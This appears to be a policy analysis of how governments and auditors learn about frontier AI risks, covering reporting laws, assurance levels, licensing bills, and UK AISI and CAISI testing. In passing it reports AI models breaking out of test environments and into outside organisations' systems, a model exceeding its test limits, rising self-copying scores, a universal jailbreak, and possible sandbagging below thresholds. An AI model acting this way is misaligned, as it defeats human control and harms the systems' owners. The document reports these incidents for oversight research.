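The gaps in reporting laws count against them only if legislators meant the laws to replace government knowledge, and the laws' strongest defenders deny this. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that helping the public and policymakers understand the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation at present. Rules can do this before anyone agrees on which abilities are dangerous, and they can help officials recognise those abilities when they appear. On this view, a government should not wait until it understands the models to regulate the companies, because the companies hold much of the evidence it needs.

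Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company as a whole. A law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and generalist officials can follow it more easily. The threshold would cover a start-up with rich investors, and it would ease the jurisdiction problem because officials could tell whether a developer was covered without knowing anything about a particular model. A covered developer would be accountable for its activities generally, including internal use of its models, protection against sabotage by staff, and risks that arise when several models work together. American law regulates banks in much this way because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, but it regulates medicines individually because a drug does not usually change after it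 is made.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which regulating early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise presents disclosure as the source of the information that later policy will rest on.

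The laws allow for some of this learning. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and New York's office can add reporting duties as it learns what is missing. Officials could also see patterns across several companies' reports that no single developer can see. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect society to keep relying on developers' own research even if outside testing expands greatly, so a government with excellent testers would still want these reports.

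This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reporting laws are pointless, but it doesn't make those laws a substitute for government expertise, because officials learn from reports only if they can interpret and check them. SB 53 itself contains many reporting duties but few means of verification, so "trust but verify" describes the plan better than the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

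### What California has learned

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether California understands AI models better after eleven months of reporting under SB 53. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first public account of incidents, with names removed and figures combined, is not due until January 2027. That account could contain very little, even after a year in which models broke into several organisations, because the law defines an incident narrowly.

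The public part of SB 53 has added less than it may seem. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, and a developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card with the required contents. The law adds compulsory publication, penalties for dishonest claims and confidential information for the state about how developers use their models internally.

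One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. This is a small sign that the state is acquiring expertise. But another contributor has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project and co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, is now at OpenAI. States have to compete with the companies they regulate for people who can read these documents critically.

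### What the EU has learned

The Commission began using its new powers within about two months. In a speech on October 14, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

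The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the inquiry into both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is some evidence that regulation produces understanding, because officials could recognise an inadequate answer and had the power to ask again.

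But the process has been slow. In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, a Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officials had wanted more detail about the break-ins, including whether any victims were in the EU. The requests could not have warned officials of the incidents, which the companies had disclosed months earlier.

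The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over the events that prompted its questions. The AI Act exempts some research activity, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers apply too late in a model's development to cover some of the most informative failures.

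All the reported steps so far have been requests for documents and answers. If the replies are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself, provided the Act applies and the office has people able to do the work.

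## Checks on company reports by researchers and private auditors

Researchers and private testers also check what AI companies report. Many work only from published documents, while a few negotiate access to unreleased models and staff. Bills in Congress would require deeper checks by private organisations licensed by the government.

### What the published documents contain

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing frontier models in December 2025. System cards varied widely in what they reported about outside testers. Many left out details of the methods, and some did not name the testers, so readers could not ask them questions. Developers and testers rarely published a detailed account of how someone might use a model to cause harm, which made it hard to judge whether the tests matched the danger.

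Brundage and colleagues also checked the safety policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta against four kinds of risk. As a group, the policies fully covered theft of models and data, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The California and New York laws had similar gaps and left out social harms entirely. The EU's code of practice fully covered everything except social harms. This comparison is coarse because it does not distinguish between companies and because a policy can mention a risk without doing much about it.

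Studies of documents can show that a company broke a specific public promise, but not exactly how it ran a test or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Scoring documents for detail measures how much a company discloses rather than how much it knows. For example, if reviewers award a system card one point for each useful detail, such as the number of attempts per task, a company that makes ten weak attempts and reports the number would outscore one that makes ten thousand and doesn't report it.

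Redactions also make company reports harder to check. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June. Under that proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

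The computer scientist Thorsten Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because test results for unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies. He credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing their models' break-ins, but writes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That slightly overstates the case. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, though it could not have traced it to a hacking test without OpenAI's help.

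### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information to check developers' claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far to trust an audit. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
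| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key models; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and records of computing power; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
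| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for release. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote, in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments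 invested soon. Many of the contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they stand to gain if this market grows.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A company may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier model in its laboratory. It may also give a model new tools or loosen a filter after the auditors leave. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was built for internal research, so an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

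An AAL-2 audit could also have missed Anthropic's incidents, because it relies on samples. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs from the 141,006 in Anthropic's first search would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six that involved a break-in. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have needed to read about 55,000. Still, Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records for METR, so an auditor's request can lead a company to evidence it already holds.

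Higher levels mainly help auditors find what a company is concealing, and help less with what the company itself doesn't know. Even AAL-3 access in April would not have revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find the attack on HAWK unless someone on the audit team had thought to give it that problem.

### What testers get in practice

Many testers have worse access than AAL-1 assumes. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, so they quickly reach its limit on requests and cannot run large evaluations.

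Testers can conclude less when they have less time. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, testers can rule out a success rate above about 1%. A team that needs three weeks to run 300 attempts could run only 43 in three days, and if the model failed all of those, its success rate could still be almost 7%.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Models now score near the maximum on many routine hacking tests, and harder ones use more computing power. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp to build a benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, more than the estimated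 price of an AAL-1 audit.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the testers' dependence on the companies. Developers give testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes an unwelcome finding may lose access to the next model. So some outside testers, like the company itself, have a reason to hold back unwelcome findings, even if the company doesn't pay them.

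Companies can also choose to give outsiders more access. Anthropic has announced that it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. That could give METR much more access than outside testers usually get, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could presumably end it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. If a company objects, outsiders are unlikely to get that access unless a law requires it.

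### Licensed verifiers and three drafts of a law

About a decade ago, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues developed the idea that a government could license independent verification organisations to check companies against a public standard. She argued for these organisations in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), in support of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft bill in June.

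Under that draft, CAISI would license the verifiers, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Hadfield explains that CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could ask a court to block it.

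On July 23, the sponsors introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill transfers the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It requires a licensed verifier only for companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier may see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models the company uses only internally. It must report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within a week if new information overturns an earlier finding.

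Anthropic wrote a rival bill, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under this bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the company they check, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves.

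| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | CAISI licenses them | An Under Secretary of Commerce licenses them | They register and certify themselves |
| Who sets acceptable risk | CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts | Congress, through a test of benefits against risks; the Under Secretary approves verifiers' methods | No official; the Commerce Department could not set a standard |
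| Who can block a model | A court, if an attorney general asks | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, with no end date | Similar, and also stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

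The texts differ most on blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. A court can generally review only the 90-day orders. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

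That procedure would protect a company from a government that acts on weak evidence. It would also require officials to make their own detailed technical case, so a department without expertise would find it very hard to stop a dangerous model. The draft has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim singles out its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

According to Khan, Anthropic had asked for more in June, when it proposed testing similar to aviation's, with government power to block or reverse releases that fail. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying the October text did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Cimino also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

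None of these texts is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it the day it was introduced. When Anthropic's draft leaked, the company had shared it with a few congressional offices but had not found a sponsor. Semafor reports that the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 is one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune are still writing. Its text is not public.

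### Who would judge the verifiers

Hadfield argues that the government should license private verifiers rather than pay CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Testers can learn a great deal about a model by attacking it, but nobody knows how much testing is enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Compulsory verification would give them guaranteed access and paying clients, which would draw money and talent into the science of measurement. Brundage and colleagues add that governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists, and that private auditing avoids giving one institution too much power over AI.

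But a licensing office also needs expertise of its own, as Winter and Bullock point out. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. If Hadfield is right about the state of the science, an honest official could struggle to make that finding for any applicant. A lenient official would be approving methods on trust, but a strict one might delay the whole system, because the duty to hire a verifier begins no sooner than a year after the first licence.

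The bill's definition of acceptable risk, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, for an expected loss of $100 billion. A verifier can satisfy the rule by estimating a low chance of disaster, and an official needs to understand the model's capabilities to challenge that estimate.

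Fathom, the organisation where Hadfield's colleagues promote the idea, replies that verifiers will compete to improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. This works best when failures are frequent and visible, which catastrophes are not. Suppose a good verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a poor verifier's have a 2% chance. After ten years, the good verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record and the poor one 82%, so officials could hardly tell them apart by results.

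The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, which would expose some bad work much sooner. But if two verifiers disagreed, someone in government would have to decide which was right.

Other pressures on verifiers are weak. The FRONTIER Act protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct, so it has to rely mostly on the threat of losing a licence. Developers would choose their own verifiers. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies, and a verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. The bill does require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, but officials would have to enforce this. Evaluators would have no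 licence to lose under Anthropic's draft, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

The June draft dealt with the objection better than the bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. The Cato Institute notes that CAISI would have licensed verifiers and also run its own evaluations. The FRONTIER Act includes neither that funding nor a programme of government testing. If the Commerce Department has published methods for a technical assessment, the Act requires one before a final emergency order, but it does not require the department to develop those methods.

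Khan suggests that with so few companies, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The cost would be manageable, since even at $5 million each, yearly audits of five companies would take a quarter of the budget proposed for CAISI, although CAISI would have had many other duties. Finding staff would be harder, but private verifiers would recruit from the same small group of specialists.

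Hadfield makes a good case for spending much more on testing and for giving private testers a legal right of access, but she does not show that the government can leave the testing to them. If the tests still have to be invented, officials need people who can follow that work closely enough to repeat some of it, or a licence will mean little.

Khan warns that Congress could override state laws before there are federal tests and assessors to replace them. The FRONTIER Act sets no delay for its limits on state rules, but it gives large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks, and verification would start even later.

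## What government testers have done and what limits them

A government that licensed private verifiers would need staff who can test models themselves, and Britain and the United States already employ some. UK AISI and CAISI evaluate frontier models, often before release. So far, they are known to have found weak safeguards and unexpected behaviour more than capabilities that companies had missed or kept secret. Both offices depend on the developers' permission for access, and CAISI also needs the White House's permission to publish.

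### What UK AISI measures

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. In its first two years, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Some of its tests are sets of questions or hacking exercises that a computer can mark, while others need people and take longer. In one study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with the model. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. UK AISI also tested some AI-written instructions in a laboratory to check its scoring.

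| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with less than a year's experience | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

The institute also tests safeguards and has found a way past them in every system it has tested, though the effort required varies widely. For some kinds of harmful request, experts had to work 40 times as hard to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

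UK AISI can give the same tasks to models from several companies, including unreleased models that rival developers cannot test. The trends it finds therefore include information that no single company could report. It uses these trends to help governments prepare, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on their defences.

Results from a test before release can go out of date quickly. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI first tested could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which Anthropic supplied later, succeeded in three of ten attempts and also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten. A government whose access had ended with the first test would have kept the lower estimate of the model's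 abilities.

### The test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave both institutes access to GPT-5.5 before releasing it in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, each received a near-final version and another that refused fewer hacking requests. With the second version, the testers could measure the model's hacking ability without first defeating its safeguards.

| Tester | Main findings on hacking |
|---|---|
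| OpenAI | Passed 14 of 15 simulated network scenarios, against 11 for GPT-5.4; did not build a complete exploit for well-defended real software |
| Irregular | Solved 7 of 11 long scenarios, against 5 for GPT-5.4 |
| CAISI | Beat earlier GPT models on two sets of tasks; specialists who questioned the model saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| UK AISI | Completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts; failed on a simulated industrial system |

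UK AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take an expert 20 hours. It thought the result might mean GPT-5.5 could attack a small company's weakly secured network on its own if the attacker had already got inside. The result supports no stronger conclusion because the simulation had no active defences.

The government's capability results mostly matched OpenAI's own. The government tests mainly added a comparison with other companies' models. The best result any model had achieved on the 32-step attack was three successes in ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten. UK AISI later reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5 as well.

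Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards, meaning one that works on harmful requests in general. This mattered more for GPT-5.5 than for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI planned to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly check the final version before its release.

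Officials therefore learned that one version of the safeguards was weak, but they had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the next version was strong. The first jailbreak had taken six hours to find, so officials could have learned something useful from even a few days of retesting. Transformer adds that OpenAI had no obligation to act on the testers' findings. OpenAI did act, but it also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

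UK AISI also told OpenAI, which had not known, that one of OpenAI's models had gone beyond the limits of the test that began in July. CAISI, the American institute, has fewer public results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because companies write the system cards and may have left out findings that CAISI reported.

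### CAISI's work and its budget

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that the details later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. This makes the agreements' terms harder for outsiders to check, though it does not mean the agreements ended.

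CAISI's studies of Chinese models did not depend on such agreements. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites evaluations of DeepSeek's models that CAISI published in September 2025 and May 2026. CAISI compared the models with American ones and found significant security weaknesses. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. CAISI could check that estimate because anyone can download V4.

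CAISI has little money for this work. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* gives its budget as $15 million a year and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI action plan. According to Transformer, the $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

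Published comparisons of CAISI with UK AISI give different ratios, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while an Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The loan accounts for the difference, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. CAISI would therefore need about as much as UK AISI already gets.

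A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Lawmakers wanted to add more, but a procedural rule prevented them. Money alone would not solve CAISI's staffing problem. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. CAISI has some very experienced people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, but its staff is less than a third the size of UK AISI's.

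CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that treats such experience as disqualifying will struggle to recruit them.

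No law obliges the companies or the rest of the government to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI had only a marginal role in the June decisions to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it appears to have tested one of the models days earlier. So a government can have competent testers and still make decisions without using what they know.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gives the main testing roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

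Section 3(a) requires these agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to choose a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The definition depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute, but it considers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

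Under Section 3(b), developers may take part in a voluntary framework, which has three elements.

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. This allows testing well before release, but a developer that does not realise what its model can do may see no reason to ask.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before wider release, but the period in the order ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.
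- The developer and the government choose those partners together. The purpose is to let defenders, especially those who run critical infrastructure, find and repair weaknesses early.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing. Trump postponed that version hours before its signing was due to be announced, according to CyberScoop. Thirty days would have been plenty of time to find the attack on HAWK, but Anthropic's researchers took nearly that long to confirm the attack on weakened AES.

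Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. So officials could establish that a model was dangerous and still have no power under the order to delay its release. They would have to use other law, as they did in June when they turned to export controls.

Section 2 of the order, on defence, creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. The section also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Even if officials never block a release, test results can help them decide what to repair by showing which attacks a new model makes easy.

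### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On August 3, a White House official told reporters that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The government has not published its AI framework, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and the framework is not. Gizmodo wrote that the June order required the framework to be classified, but the order uses that word only for the benchmarking process. The administration could therefore publish its procedures without revealing how it measures hacking ability.

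The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government produced 132 pages in September, with almost everything of interest blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

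There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that had the questions could train a model to do well on them, or just badly enough to stay under the threshold, and an attacker could learn which methods worry the government most. These reasons do not justify secrecy about how a company applies for a determination, how long officials have to respond, or whether a company can appeal.

Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. If the benchmark left out attacks on industrial control systems, the NSA would find that a model skilled at them was below the threshold, and nobody else would see the test it used.

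Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none and early access to a powerful model is valuable.

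These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work, and under Liu's plan it would also designate the assessors. The centres could still catch technical errors, which are probably the most common kind. To reduce the risk of political pressure, the assessors could also report to Congress, whose intelligence committees routinely handle classified material.

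### Who controls CAISI's findings

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

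The halt was meant to be temporary, but CAISI had not resumed publishing by early November, according to ABC News. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its findings help researchers and companies. OpenAI had also asked for more money and support for CAISI.

CAISI could still brief officials about models despite the halt, but outside experts could no longer check its methods, and businesses lost a source of warnings about the models they use. As a workable compromise, UK AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret but publishes scores, general methods and the main reasons the scores might be wrong.

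CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. All of these accounts rely on unnamed officials.

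Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that the change could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both effects are plausible, and after June testers would understandably want more direct access to decision-makers. But combining that access with the halt on publication creates a problem, because if CAISI's findings go only to the White House, outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what officials decided.

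### What allies and other states can learn

Most of the leading models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, so its access depends partly on the US government. According to AISI, the two countries' institutes had earlier agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before American officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

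Politico, which broke the story, also reported that the companies did not object and that Anthropic then limited UK AISI's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The White House soon changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

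The restriction lasted only about two weeks, but it showed that UK AISI can lose early access at Washington's request even when the companies are willing to give it. It may also have hurt the United States. UK AISI has a larger staff than CAISI and a better public record of finding weaknesses, so delaying its tests could leave American officials with less information about American models.

A state with no leading developer and no special agreement can still learn a lot. It can buy access to released models and try to jailbreak them as a criminal would. It can also download open-weight models and test them thoroughly, including by training them further. According to external data cited by UK AISI, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed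 models could handle tasks about 1.8 to 3.3 times as long as open models could. A state that tested only open models would have a rough idea of what was coming, but would see each advance only after closed models had it.

Unreleased models are much harder for governments to access. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the US worried about being left behind when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview mainly to American organisations. UK AISI did get access, which suggests that a state can earn it by employing testers whose work is useful to the developer. The EU's legal right to evaluate models is harder for a company or a foreign government to withdraw than access earned this way.

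### What governments know that companies do not

A developer can measure how well its model finds and exploits software flaws. It knows much less about which flaws foreign intelligence services are already using, which power stations still run unpatched software, or which step has stopped a particular terrorist group from making a weapon. Government agencies hold some of this information in secret, and it affects how dangerous a capability is. For example, modest help with the one step an attacker has failed at may matter more than expert help with steps the attacker has already mastered.

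Secret information can also improve the tests. A specialist who knows how real attackers work can write tasks that resemble their methods without giving the company the underlying intelligence. UK AISI has close links to people with this knowledge. According to Transformer, the institute's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. In the United States, the NSA has comparable expertise in hacking, and the Energy Department has its own national security specialists and supercomputers.

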